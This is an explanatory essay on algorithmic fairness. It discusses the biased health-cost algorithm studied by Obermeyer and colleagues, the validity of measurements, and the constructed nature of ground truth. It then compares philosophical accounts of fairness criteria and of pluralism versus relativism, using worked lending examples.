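The next kind of fault is in the outcome a system predicts. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients with the greatest need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

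The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs as a proxy for need, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less on average. Obermeyer and colleagues list several likely reasons, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Because Black patients cost less at the same level of illness, they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic referral, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also indicated that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

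To estimate the effect on who got help, the team simulated replacing white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation never brought in sick white patients from below the threshold, so its result is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would select. For a more realistic guide, the team trained three new algorithms in the same way except for the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3%.

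| Outcome predicted | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three outcomes seem reasonable, and the algorithms differ by only a few percentage points in the costs and illnesses they capture. Yet the Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the team and the manufacturer predicted a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

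Obermeyer and colleagues showed that spending was a bad measure of need without having a perfect measure to replace it. They write that there is "no single, precise way" to measure health, and they used several imperfect measures, such as diagnoses, blood sugar and kidney function. All of them showed that the scores understated Black patients' needs. The same reasoning ruled out the all-male set of doctors. But the health measures don't show whether a hospital should predict avoidable costs or chronic conditions. The Black share is 21.0% with the first and 26.7% with the second.

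The result also depends on what the programme is for. The algorithm's stated goal was to identify patients with complex health needs, and it failed by that standard. A hospital that cared only about its budget could say that cost was its real target, not a proxy. Blood test results would not disprove this, so critics would have to make the moral argument that sick patients matter more than savings.

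### Contested constructs and validity

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use terms from the social sciences to describe this kind of mistake. They call things like medical need, criminal risk and teaching ability constructs, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. The rule for inferring a construct, such as "need equals future costs", is an operationalisation. They argue that many harms from algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation.

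One check is reliability, or low noise, which means that repeated measurements agree when the thing measured hasn't changed. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a measure of effectiveness based on pupils' test results. A swing that large is reason to doubt the measure, even without an agreed definition of good teaching. Britain's Universal Credit benefit had a similar fault. It could count two monthly wages of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April, as £2,000 for one month, so the same salary could be counted differently depending on when a person had applied.

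The other check is validity, which is the extent to which the measure captures the right thing. Validity corresponds roughly to low bias. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and treat it as a matter of degree.

| Aspect of validity | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's score jumps from 6 to 96 |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests miss undetected crimes and include false arrests |
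| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher with excellent reviews gets a low score |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else? | Medical costs reflect access to care as well as illness |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts? | Patients with equal predicted costs differ in health |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already know? | Students with rich parents have low incomes but good healthcare, which is odd if income measures social position |
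| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Sick patients miss out on extra care |

None of these checks requires the true value of the construct, but each requires independent evidence, which may be missing. COMPAS's scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, and Jacobs and Wallach say this agreement would give a false sense of security. Courts have nothing like the blood tests that the hospital could compare with its spending figures. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade the work of other models. Agreement between two such graders may likewise mean only that they share a fault.

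Fairness is a construct, and Jacobs and Wallach call it "essentially contested" because people understand it in several ways that can conflict. They argue that disputes like the one over COMPAS are about values, even though they look like disagreements about measurement. Evidence can help resolve disagreements that are about measurement. For example, two people may agree that fairness means not burdening innocent members of one group more than those of another, but disagree about whether arrest records are good enough to check it. Better data could settle their disagreement, but not a disagreement between one of them and somebody who thinks fairness means calibration.

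Jacobs and Wallach ask developers to state which understanding of fairness they are measuring, without requiring everyone to agree on one first. This is practical advice, but it answers only part of the collapse objection, because tests of validity can rule out bad measures of an ideal without ruling out the ideal itself when it is bad. A company could announce that fairness means favouring applicants from good families and then measure this precisely.

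### From a concept to a metric

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, try to justify the ideal as well as the measure. They distinguish a broad concept, such as fairness, from a conception, a specific interpretation of it. An assessor first asks what the concept is for and picks the conception that best serves that purpose in the given setting. The assessor then breaks the conception down into things that can be measured.

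Their insurance example, taken from Baumann and Loi, shows how much the second step can settle. Suppose an insurer covers two equally large groups of drivers whose claims average £600 and £400 a year. Under "chance solidarity", people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck, so the premiums should be £600 and £400. Under "risk solidarity", everyone shares all the costs, so everyone should pay £500. Demographic parity, here equal average premiums for both groups, fits only risk solidarity, while predictive parity, here equal expected claims for equal premiums, fits only chance solidarity. An insurer that professed chance solidarity but tested for demographic parity would be using the wrong metric by its own standard.

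This step can depend on facts as well as logic. The philosopher John Rawls held that economic inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. Equal loan approval rates for rich and poor groups may not serve this principle, because simulations by Liu and colleagues showed that equal rates can harm a disadvantaged group by giving its members loans they can't repay. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp conclude that a bank following Rawls should instead equalise false-positive rates, where a false positive is a loan that the borrower fails to repay. This metric is also a proxy, since a bank could equalise the rates by making more bad loans to the richer group, which would help nobody. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recognise that Rawls cared about how well off the poorest are, and would measure that directly if equalising false-positive rates didn't improve it.

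The first step is less secure. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the main purpose of fairness is to guide human interactions in ways that promote social harmony and trust. Someone who thinks fairness means giving people what they are owed, even when this causes conflict, will reject that test. People who accept it may still disagree about which conception of fairness passes. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that Rawls's view and chance solidarity can lead to different premiums, because the poorest drivers might gain from a bigger subsidy. Since they expect such disputes to remain difficult, they advise assessors to publish which conception they chose and why.

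Their approach does rule out some standards. They imagine dividing justice into "a-justice", for decision processes whose names begin with a letter from a to m, and "b-justice" for the rest. The distinction is precise, but it serves no purpose and matches no real difference between the processes, so we can reject it without a complete theory of justice.

### Are ground truths arbitrary?

Even the datasets that engineers call ground truth are products of human choices. Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, calls the work of making and using them "ground-truthing", which includes defining the problem and collecting, cleaning and labelling the data. For one face-detection dataset of 32,203 images, one person drew boxes around the faces in each image and two others checked them. Somebody first had to decide what would count as a face, for example whether to include a blurred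 one in a crowd. A different decision would have produced a different dataset and then a different algorithm. This also applies to algorithms that learn without labels, because researchers usually use labelled datasets to show that these algorithms work.

Jaton describes many of these choices as arbitrary, and in one place as "arbitrary (but justifiable)". The qualification matters because his examples show only that the engineers could have chosen differently. They don't show that the engineers had no reason for their choice or that every alternative was as good.

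*Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a model trained to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, which was right 74% of the time. When researchers merged the types into 5, a new model was right 92% of the time. Högberg and colleagues say that neither scheme is "right" until someone specifies the use. The higher accuracy doesn't show that the 5 types are better, because telling fewer types apart is easier. If a mission planner needs to avoid soft sand and the shorter list groups it with firm ground, the more accurate model is worse for choosing a landing site. The choice of categories depends on what people need them for, but once the categories are fixed, the labels have to match the terrain, so labelling sand as bedrock is an error.

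A constructed ground truth can also fail when people use it. Högberg and colleagues cite a set of medical scans whose creators had processed the images in ways they didn't document, which made the task artificially easy. Performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans. The cost records in the Obermeyer study failed similarly. Predicting costs was a mistake for a programme meant to serve the sickest patients, although people had good reasons to choose it, since the data were accurate and easy to get.

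Jaton proposes counting how many of these choices a project's makers recorded hesitating over, and judging projects with higher counts as more moral. Such records would help outsiders find choices like the one to predict costs. But the count has poor validity as a measure of morality, because a team could document twenty doubts and still predict costs, while another team could choose a better outcome without hesitating. Jaton doesn't intend the count to replace principles such as equality, which he considers crucial for fighting discriminatory systems.

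Some choices are arbitrary, such as whether the box around a face should include the ears. If nothing else depends on the choice, either rule will do, but everyone drawing the boxes should follow the same one. Otherwise their disagreement adds noise to the data.

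## Is there one correct fairness criterion or several?

The choice of fairness criterion can determine who gets a loan. Philosophers disagree about whether one criterion is correct everywhere, and an imaginary bank makes their answers easier to compare.

A bank receives 1,000 applications from a country's ethnic majority and 1,000 from a minority, and looks only at income. In both groups, 90% of high earners and 60% of low earners would repay a loan. The bank therefore gives each applicant a score of 90% or 60% and lends only to the high earners. Because of past discrimination, 800 of the majority applicants have high incomes, but only 200 of the minority applicants do.

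| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a loan | 80% | 20% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Good borrowers refused | 14% | 73% |
| Would-be defaulters approved | 50% | 6% |

The scores are calibrated and the approvals are equally precise for both groups. But the bank fails demographic parity, and minority applicants who would repay are five times as likely to be refused as majority applicants who would repay.

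### Calibration as the only candidate

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests the usual criteria on a case simple enough that any unfairness would be obvious. Each person gets a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%.

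In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have 60% coins and 10 have 40% coins. If the coins land heads at exactly their labeled rates, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the algorithm predicts heads for 12 people in room A and 10 in room B. Its false-positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, its miss rate is 10% and 40%, and its precision is 75% and 60%. The algorithm violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden lists. It meets only calibration within groups, which it cannot violate because its scores are the true chances.

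A fair algorithm must meet every criterion that is necessary for fairness. This algorithm is fair but fails ten criteria, so none of the ten is necessary. It applies the same rule to everyone, and the gaps between the rooms arise because room A's coins are easier to predict than room B's. Hedden defends calibration on the ground that, without it, the same score would be evidence of different risks for members of different groups. He concludes only that calibration may be necessary, and doubts that it is sufficient.

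The bank's scores pass this test. Hedden argues that the high refusal rate among good minority borrowers could be a sign of unfairness, but it doesn't make the scores unfair. The unfairness may come from the discrimination that lowered minority incomes or from the bank's use of the scores, and the remedy may lie there too. He compares this to a city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour. If the charge falls heavily on poor drivers, the city can keep it and cut their income tax.

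One weakness of the coin example is that nobody has been oppressed for being in room A. Hedden accepts this but replies that a single counterexample can refute a claim about all fair algorithms. He is right, but someone could make the narrower claim that equal error rates are necessary when the groups have a history of oppression, which the example doesn't test.

The main objection is that the same method also works against calibration. In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher imagines a city looking for houses with lead paint, which is more common in the homes of its Black residents. Lead can poison children and removing it is comparatively cheap, so the city gives every house the top score of 10 and treats them all. Black-owned homes with a score of 10 are then more likely to contain lead than white-owned homes with the same score, which violates calibration, but nobody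 has a reasonable complaint. Hedden could answer that this score is a decision to treat the house, whereas his argument concerns predictions. That reply is plausible, but it means that calibration constrains the bank's scores without settling who should get the loans.

Calibration can also require scoring people by their group, which looks unfair. Suppose the bank has no income data and knows only each applicant's ethnic group. Overall, 84% of majority applicants and 66% of minority applicants would repay, so calibrated scores would have to be 84% for every majority applicant and 66% for every minority applicant. Hedden discusses a similar case with coins. He suggests that it may be a real dilemma, but says that if he had to drop one requirement, it would be blindness to group membership rather than calibration. That has a serious drawback, because judging individual borrowers by their ethnicity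 is a standard example of discrimination.

### Comparing applicants who are alike

Fabian Beigang tries to remove the conflict between the criteria rather than choose one. In a thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* (2023), and an article, *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023), he modifies equal error rates and equal precision using matching, a statistical method that compares members of different groups who are alike in other respects.

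An analyst could match the bank's applicants by income, taking 200 high earners and 200 low earners from each group. In each matched set, 300 people would repay. The bank lends to 200, of whom 180 repay. In both sets, precision is 90%, and the bank refuses 40% of good borrowers and approves 20% of would-be defaulters. The conflict disappears because the matched sets have the same base rate, which is one of the exceptions in the impossibility theorems.

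The result depends on which traits the analyst uses to match applicants. Matching on income assumes that a low income is a legitimate reason to refuse somebody. A critic who thinks the bank should allow for discriminatory wages might match on education instead, and if minority graduates earn less than majority ones, a gap will reappear. The disagreement about criteria then becomes one about which differences between applicants should count, much like the choice between comparing all of Berkeley's applicants and comparing them within departments. Fleisher adds that matching relies on idealised assumptions that often fail in real cases.

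Beigang also separates predictive fairness from allocative fairness, which concerns who gets what. So someone could accept that the bank's predictions are fair to both groups and still consider its lending decisions unfair.

### Deriving the measure from one theory

A monist can also let the fairness measure vary and keep the principle behind it fixed. In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, Buijsman (2023) does this with Rawls's difference principle, a rule about benefiting the worst-off. He advises developers to focus on the type of error that most affects people's welfare, and to accept lower accuracy when it leaves the worst-off better off in absolute terms.

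For loans, that error is approving people who can't repay, as in Buijsman's work with Veluwenkamp. For a cancer diagnosis, he expects missed cases to do more harm than false alarms, at least if doctors check the result before starting treatment. For jobs and education, Rawls gives priority to a different principle, fair equality of opportunity. Buijsman thinks some form of demographic parity usually fits that principle best, so the same theory leads to three different measures.

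Buijsman applies the difference principle to a study of mortgage applications by Zou and Khern-am-nuai. The study's fairness-adjusted model raised the number of approved Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494 and lowered their average loan from about $258,000 to $164,000. The overall false-positive rate rose by 362%. The new model was a clear improvement by demographic parity, since it nearly closed the gap in approval rates. Buijsman thinks it may have left Black applicants worse off, because many of the new borrowers may have been unable to repay. The study did not report how many, so this is a guess.

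Suppose the imaginary bank lends to 100 more low earners, of whom 60 will repay and 40 will default, and each repaid loan benefits the borrower by one unit. If each default harms the borrower by one unit, the 100 people gain 20 units between them. If it harms the borrower by two units, they lose 20. They break even at 1.5 units, so on the difference principle the bank should lend to them if a default does less harm than that, provided it can afford to. None of the four rows in the table shows how much a default harms the borrower. The principle doesn't single out the minority, because the 200 low earners in the majority are just as poor.

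Equalising false-positive rates would not protect these borrowers. To raise the minority's rate from 6% to the majority's 50%, the bank would have to make 375 more loans to low earners, and 150 of those loans would default. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives another reason to check a measure's effects. In its college admissions example, following several popular fairness criteria produces a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than the college could get by aiming directly for diversity and preparation.

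The difficulty for Buijsman's approach is the choice of Rawls. A utilitarian would count gains to rich borrowers as well, and a libertarian might say the bank can lend to whomever it likes. Buijsman acknowledges that other theories would lead to different choices and says his proposal should not be the ultimate guide. He has worked out what one theory implies, but a monist still has to show that the theory is correct. Rawls also meant his principles for the basic institutions of a whole society. Buijsman rightly replies that companies help shape that society, but it doesn't follow that each company must apply the difference principle to its own decisions.

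### Different standards for different contexts

Fleisher uses the term "contextualism" for the view that different fairness criteria are correct in different contexts. The philosophers Castro, O'Brien and Schwan defend this view and describe moral reasoning about algorithms as having three levels. The deepest level contains fundamental moral principles, such as maximising welfare. Together with the facts of a situation, these imply a more specific egalitarian principle, such as that everyone should have an equal chance of some good. A fairness measure is appropriate if it tracks that specific principle well enough.

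In one example, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan describe an employer who uses an aptitude test. In both groups, 90% of the applicants it rates as qualified are qualified, and 90% of those it rates as unqualified are unqualified. The test identifies 180 of the 190 qualified minority applicants (95%) but only 45 of the 55 qualified majority applicants (82%), so its error rates are unequal. They still consider it fair, because more of the minority applicants are qualified as a result of discrimination by other employers, and the test helps to reduce that disadvantage. They judge COMPAS unfair, although its statistics follow the same pattern, because its errors fall more heavily on a group that is already disadvantaged. If they are right about both cases, a correct fairness criterion can't depend on the statistics alone.

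They discuss three egalitarian principles, which give different verdicts on the bank:

- Formal equality of opportunity requires the bank to consider all applicants and judge them on relevant merits. The income rule passes, since income predicts repayment equally well in both groups.
- Substantive equality of opportunity also requires that people have had a sufficient chance to acquire those merits. The rule fails, because discrimination has lowered minority incomes.
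- Luck egalitarianism holds that nobody should be worse off than others through no choice of their own. The rule fails again, and now a majority applicant born into poverty has a complaint too.

Contextualists have to say which principle applies to a particular bank, and why. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan deliberately leave this open. Their three levels also allow for a single fundamental principle, so one can accept several fairness measures and still hold that one principle justifies them all. A utilitarian and a follower of Rawls could choose the same measure for different reasons.

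Fleisher has two objections to contextualism. He finds it suspicious to multiply kinds of fairness to rescue some statistical formulas, and he thinks each criterion has counterexamples within its own context. Suppose a school gives money to pupils at risk of dropping out, and equal error rates seem the right test. If the school then decides to favour Black pupils to redress past wrongs, more of them will get money they didn't strictly need, and the error rates will differ. Fleisher considers this fair, even though the context (the good, the groups and the setting) hasn't changed. This is a problem for anyone who says that equal error rates are necessary in that context, but less of one for Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, who ask only that a measure approximate the relevant principle and expect any measure to fail sometimes.

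Another way to choose the standard is to look at what is being distributed. Wielinga, in *Complex Equality and Algorithmic Fairness*, draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that each social good has its own rule of distribution, which depends on what the good means to the community. On this view, healthcare should go to those who need it, and letting money decide who gets it is a kind of tyranny. Wielinga applies this to an algorithm that flags people on unemployment benefits for fraud inspections. Because the benefits exist to meet need, wrongly withholding them is a serious harm. False flags should therefore be rare for everyone, as well as equally common across groups.

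On this view, whether the bank's income rule is acceptable depends on what the loan is for. If the loan pays for a holiday, ability to repay seems the right basis and the rule is acceptable. If it is the only way to get a home, and the community regards housing as something people need, the rule allocates by income a good that should be allocated by need. But people in a large society may not agree on what a mortgage means. Wielinga acknowledges this and leaves open where the rules of distribution come from. He also admits that race and gender are not social goods, so the theory can condemn racial discrimination but doesn't give it the central place it should have.

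### Keeping every metric

Dai and Xiao defend keeping contradictory metrics partly on the ground that dropping one leaves the people who favour it unrepresented. But their evidence for linking metrics to groups of people is weak. They cite psychological research in which people from individualist cultures tended to favour sharing goods by contribution, and people from collectivist cultures put more emphasis on equality and need. These views about who should get what don't show that any community favours equal false-positive rates, and a person who cares about need could choose a different metric for benefits than for bail.

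Dropping a metric from a developer's targets is more serious than dropping it from the report. Leaving a rate out of the report may hide nothing, because readers can calculate it from the others. For example, anyone who knows the minority's repayment rate (66%), the precision of its approvals (90%) and the share of its good borrowers refused (73%) can work out that the bank approves 6% of the minority applicants who would default. But if the bank stops trying to reduce refusals of good borrowers, the 480 good minority borrowers it refuses are worse off, whether or not the report includes the figure.

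Keeping the target doesn't guarantee them a voice either. A developer who optimises several metrics together has to give each one a weight, and a metric with a tiny weight has almost no effect. Counting metrics doesn't show how much influence people have, because some metrics are duplicates. Equal false-positive rates and equal true-negative rates are the same requirement, since the two rates always add up to 100%, so a developer who included both would count one concern twice. People's influence therefore depends on who sets the weights and tolerances. Dai and Xiao partly recognise this, since they want stakeholders to help choose the metrics and documents to state whose values each metric reflects. But people who take part in that choice and lose the argument have not been silenced, even if the developer then drops their metric.

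Dai and Xiao also argue that conflicting objectives make models more robust. In a medical imaging study they cite, adding a privacy objective made a model 2% worse on the original hospital's data but 5% better on data from other hospitals. This is a practical reason to train on several objectives, but not evidence that several standards of fairness are valid, since someone who accepts only one standard could use the extra objectives for the same purpose.

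Pluralists do not have to keep every metric. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie identify the largest sets of commonly used definitions that a yes-or-no classifier can satisfy together. A developer could avoid contradiction by choosing one of these sets, but would still need a reason to choose it over the others.

### Criteria as evidence of fairness

Fleisher proposes that the criteria are evidence of fairness, as fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of who committed a murder. He rejects the assumption that fairness consists in meeting some criterion. Fingerprints can mislead, since a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person can touch the weapon, but detectives are still right to look for them.

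A variation on the bank example, based on one by the philosopher Benjamin Eva, supports him. Suppose a second bank ignores income and uses postcodes, which its manager chose to keep the minority out. In both groups, 90% of people from rich postcodes would repay and 60% of people from poor ones would. The postcodes divide the applicants exactly as income did, so all the figures in the table stay the same. This is redlining, the practice of refusing loans to Black neighbourhoods in order to refuse Black applicants, and it is clearly unfair. The first bank may be unfair too, but not for that reason. Since the two banks have identical statistics, the statistics can't be what makes the second one guilty of redlining.

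The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the result would be if the system were fair. Suppose a regulator thinks that one bank in five is unfair, that 60% of unfair banks would show a gap like this one, and that 20% of fair banks would. Finding the gap raises the probability that this bank is unfair from 20% to 43%, which is enough to justify an investigation but not a conviction. If the regulator then learns that differences in income explain the gap, the gap becomes much weaker evidence of deliberate discrimination, though it is still evidence of the history that produced those incomes.

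A single fact about fairness can coexist with many measures of it. Fleisher gives the example of a credit score that people use to judge whether they can afford a loan. A fair score should mean the same thing for everyone, so a failure of calibration would be a warning sign. Unequal error rates would be only weak evidence of unfairness, because the theorems imply that we should expect them even from a fair score when repayment rates differ between groups. In decisions about jailing defendants before trial, however, Fleisher thinks that unequal false-positive rates are strong evidence of unfairness and outweigh the evidence from calibration. The same idea of fairness could lie behind both judgements, such as the idea that a rule is fair if nobody could reasonably reject it.

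Fleisher's account also explains why optimising for a criterion can go wrong. The first bank could equalise the rates at which it refuses good borrowers in the two groups by turning away about two thirds of the majority's high earners. This would close the gap without giving the minority any more loans. Fleisher calls this news management, because it changes the evidence without changing the cause. He allows that enforcing a criterion can sometimes help, for example when faulty training data has miscalibrated a score and recalibrating it removes the fault.

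The account doesn't define fairness. To use it, an assessor needs moral principles and knowledge of the situation, and people who disagree about the principles will interpret the same gap differently. Some will also deny that a gap is only evidence of unfairness. If innocent members of one group go to jail more often than innocent members of another, an egalitarian may say that this unequal burden is itself unjust, whatever caused it. Fleisher replies that very different processes can produce the same distribution, and that the wrong lies in things like discrimination and a lack of equal respect. The example of the two banks only partly supports him, because it shows that the process matters without ruling out that the outcome matters too.

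### One dispute or several

The verdicts on the first bank, which used income, vary widely.

| View | Is the bank's income rule fair? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The scores pass | Whether a score means the same for both groups |
| Matching | The predictions pass if matched by income | Which characteristics the analyst matches |
| Difference principle | No, if lending to low earners would help them | How much a default harms the borrower |
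| Contextualism | Yes on formal equality of opportunity, no on substantive | Which principle applies to lending |
| Walzer's social goods | Yes for a luxury, perhaps not for a home | What the loan means to the community |
| All metrics together | It misses some by a wide margin | The weights and tolerances |
| Evidence | The gap calls for an investigation | The bank's motives and the source of the gap |

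These views might be rival accounts of one thing, or accounts of different things that are all called "fair." The first possibility fits what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an "essentially contested concept," a term he introduced in 1956 for ideas such as democracy and social justice. Calling something democratic is usually praise, but people rank the parts of democracy, such as elections and equal participation, differently. Gallie also required that people in such a dispute trace their ideas back to an exemplar whose authority they all accept. Otherwise, they may be using one word for several concepts.

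Fairness in lending seems to meet this condition, at least roughly. People who hold any of these views can agree that two applicants who differ only in ethnicity should normally get the same answer, and that the redlining bank acts wrongly. They disagree about what else matters and how much.

Leaving out the word "fair" shows how much of the disagreement is verbal. Without it, Hedden's claim is that a score of 60% means the same for both groups, and Buijsman's is that the bank should lend to low earners if this would benefit them. Both claims can be true, so this apparent conflict comes from using one word for both predictions and decisions. Other conflicts remain. Suppose a woman has a 60% chance of repaying, her income is low because of discrimination, and the bank would have to charge its other customers slightly more to lend to her. Two people could accept all of these facts and still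 disagree about whether the bank should lend to her. That disagreement isn't verbal, because the bank can't both lend to her and refuse.

Dai and Xiao instead model fairness on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. Chess, football and tag are all games, although no feature is shared by all games and only games. Dai and Xiao infer that no single metric can capture fairness and that using all the available metrics preserves the most information. This may be good advice for describing a system, but a bank has to choose between lending rules that different ideas of fairness support, and understanding what a game is doesn't require a choice like that.

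Gallie thought such disputes could continue indefinitely, with good arguments on several sides. Even so, one side could be right. A monist can say there is one correct answer about the woman's loan, and any remaining sense of unfairness is a mistake. A pluralist can also think the bank should lend to her, but will add that the customers who pay for it have a legitimate complaint.

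## How plural standards differ from relativism

Suppose a bank's owner announces that fairness means putting applicants from good families first. According to the collapse objection, a pluralist can't call this standard wrong without becoming a monist or a relativist. The full argument has four premises:

1. To call a standard of fairness wrong, a person must compare it with some further standard of what is fair.
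2. The further standard has authority either for everyone or only for people who share a certain outlook.
3. If it has authority for everyone, it is the one true standard, and monism is correct.
4. If it has authority only for people who share an outlook, then the owner, who doesn't share it, has no reason to accept the verdict, and relativism is correct.

A pluralist who wants to avoid both conclusions has to reject at least one premise.

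In *Moral relativism*, the philosopher David Wong (1998) separates three doctrines called relativism. Descriptive relativism holds that people's moral views differ widely, even on central matters. Meta-ethical relativism holds that there is no single true or most justified morality. Normative relativism holds that it is wrong to judge or interfere with people who live by a different morality. The first doesn't imply the second, since people also disagree about plain facts. The second doesn't imply the third, because if no morality is true for everyone, "don't interfere" isn't true for everyone either. The collapse objection concerns the strong form of the second doctrine, in which a standard is correct only relative to somebody's outlook.

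### Berlin's objective values

Isaiah Berlin, an Oxford historian of ideas, rejected premise 3. In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism* (Berlin, 1998), a passage from his last essay, he denies that choosing between kindness and concentration camps is a matter of taste, like taking milk in coffee. He holds that people pursue many different values, but a finite number, and that these values are objective in the sense that pursuing them is part of being human. Someone with enough imagination can therefore understand a value they don't share and see how they might have pursued it in other circumstances. Scholars call the limit of this understanding Berlin's "human horizon".

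On this view, liberty and equality can both be real goods for everyone even if no third value determines how much of one to give up for the other. Premise 3 is wrong because a standard can have authority for everyone without being the only one that does.

The horizon is less useful for ruling values out. Berlin finds Nazi values detestable and thinks people must fight them, by war if necessary, but he doesn't consider the Nazis insane. He can understand how people with enough false beliefs could see those values as their only salvation. So a value can be within the horizon and still be wicked. His main objection to the Nazis is that they were "totally misguided about the facts", for example in believing that some people are subhuman.

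That argument works against many prejudiced standards. A bank that refuses to lend to a minority because it considers them bad risks is mistaken if they repay as often as other people with the same income. But suppose the bank's owner says, "I know other families repay just as well. I prefer mine because loyalty comes first." He has made no factual mistake, and most people understand loyalty. A relativist could detest the rule and campaign against it just as Berlin could.

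A defender of plural standards might appeal to Berlin's claim that all human beings must have some values in common, and say that these values set a moral minimum, but would then have to say what the values are and how much they count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Berlin's account of pluralism contains many ambiguities. Also, the fact that people pursue something doesn't show that it is worth pursuing, since people have pursued domination throughout history.

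Berlin also argues, on political grounds, that monism leads to despotism because people who believe they know the one truth will feel entitled to command everyone else. Some monists have thought this way, but monism doesn't require it, since a person can believe there is one right answer without being confident of knowing it. John Stuart Mill judged everything by its effect on happiness, yet he was one of the great defenders of liberty.

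### Wong's limits from what morality is for

Wong also rejects premise 3, but he bases the limits on the purposes morality serves. When he was growing up in a Chinese American family in the Midwest, his mother put responsibilities first, especially those to family, and couldn't understand the American obsession with happiness. He partly agreed with her. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) argues that people on opposite sides of such conflicts often accept the same values but rank them differently.

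He concedes that disagreement alone proves nothing. People may lack evidence, or believe what flatters them, as when successful people overlook the help they had. But he argues that some disagreements would survive better evidence and more honesty, and that his theory explains them best. According to his theory, moralities developed to help people cooperate and to help each person reconcile their own motives. Several moralities can do both, within limits set by human nature.

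The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Wong's earlier book, *Natural Moralities*, explains two of these limits. People are partly selfish, so a workable morality needs some norm of reciprocity, or returning good for good. Children need close care to become capable adults, so a workable morality must also support families or similar relationships. Within such limits, the norms a group accepts determine what is right for its members. Wong calls this view "pluralistic relativism". He rejects premise 3 for the limits and accepts a mild form of relativism about the choices within them.

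A village credit club that lends first to members' relatives and a national bank that treats all strangers alike could both pass Wong's test. A society that accepted savings from everyone but lent only to high-status families would probably fail it for lack of reciprocity. In the same way, facts about the body rule out some diets, such as one of sand, without determining a single best one.

The review suggests that few people feel as torn as Wong did. Most who admit that an opponent is reasonable still think the opponent is wrong. The review still finds Wong's case strong, because his case can rest on the claim that human nature limits the range of moralities without singling one out.

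It is harder to settle whose norms count. The review imagines a few Confucian families in the United States who want American society to put more weight on family duties. If the majority's norms apply, these families are wrong simply because they are outnumbered. If the Confucian tradition's norms apply, the families are right as members of that tradition but still wrong as Americans. Most people belong to several groups, so moral truth could end up varying from person to person, which Wong wants to avoid. A national bank would likewise have to decide which group's norms apply to nearly every customer.

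Groups can also come to accept norms under pressure. Hereditary hierarchies have kept order for centuries, and many people at the bottom have accepted their place. The review says that moral truth surely can't come from coercion, and that Wong is aware of the problem but needs to say more about it.

The limits are also open to dispute. If everyone can overcome self-interest completely, as Mahayana Buddhism teaches, the argument from selfishness to reciprocity loses its basis. A universalist can also treat the rules of the credit club and the bank as applications of one principle to different circumstances. Wong answers that groups also rank values differently.

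### Rawls's overlapping consensus

John Rawls's reply is best read as rejecting premise 2. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the source of the difference principle, he assumed that people's considered judgements lead to roughly the same principles, or divide along a few main lines. He later decided this was unrealistic. *Liberalism and Pluralism*, a review of four books, quotes him as attributing "all differences" between *A Theory of Justice* and *Political Liberalism* (1993) to his attempts to address the lasting pluralism of liberal societies.

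In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls asks how citizens with different religions and philosophies can share principles of justice. He answers that each can accept the principles for their own reasons. A Christian might oppose ethnic discrimination in lending because everyone is equal before God, a socialist because it deepens inequality, and a utilitarian because it does more harm than good. Rawls calls such agreement an overlapping consensus. It is more stable than a truce, which either side would break if it became strong enough.

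Rawls describes the shared principles as reasonable and leaves citizens to judge, by their own philosophies, whether the principles are true. The principles' authority therefore depends neither on a proof that they hold for everyone nor on a single outlook.

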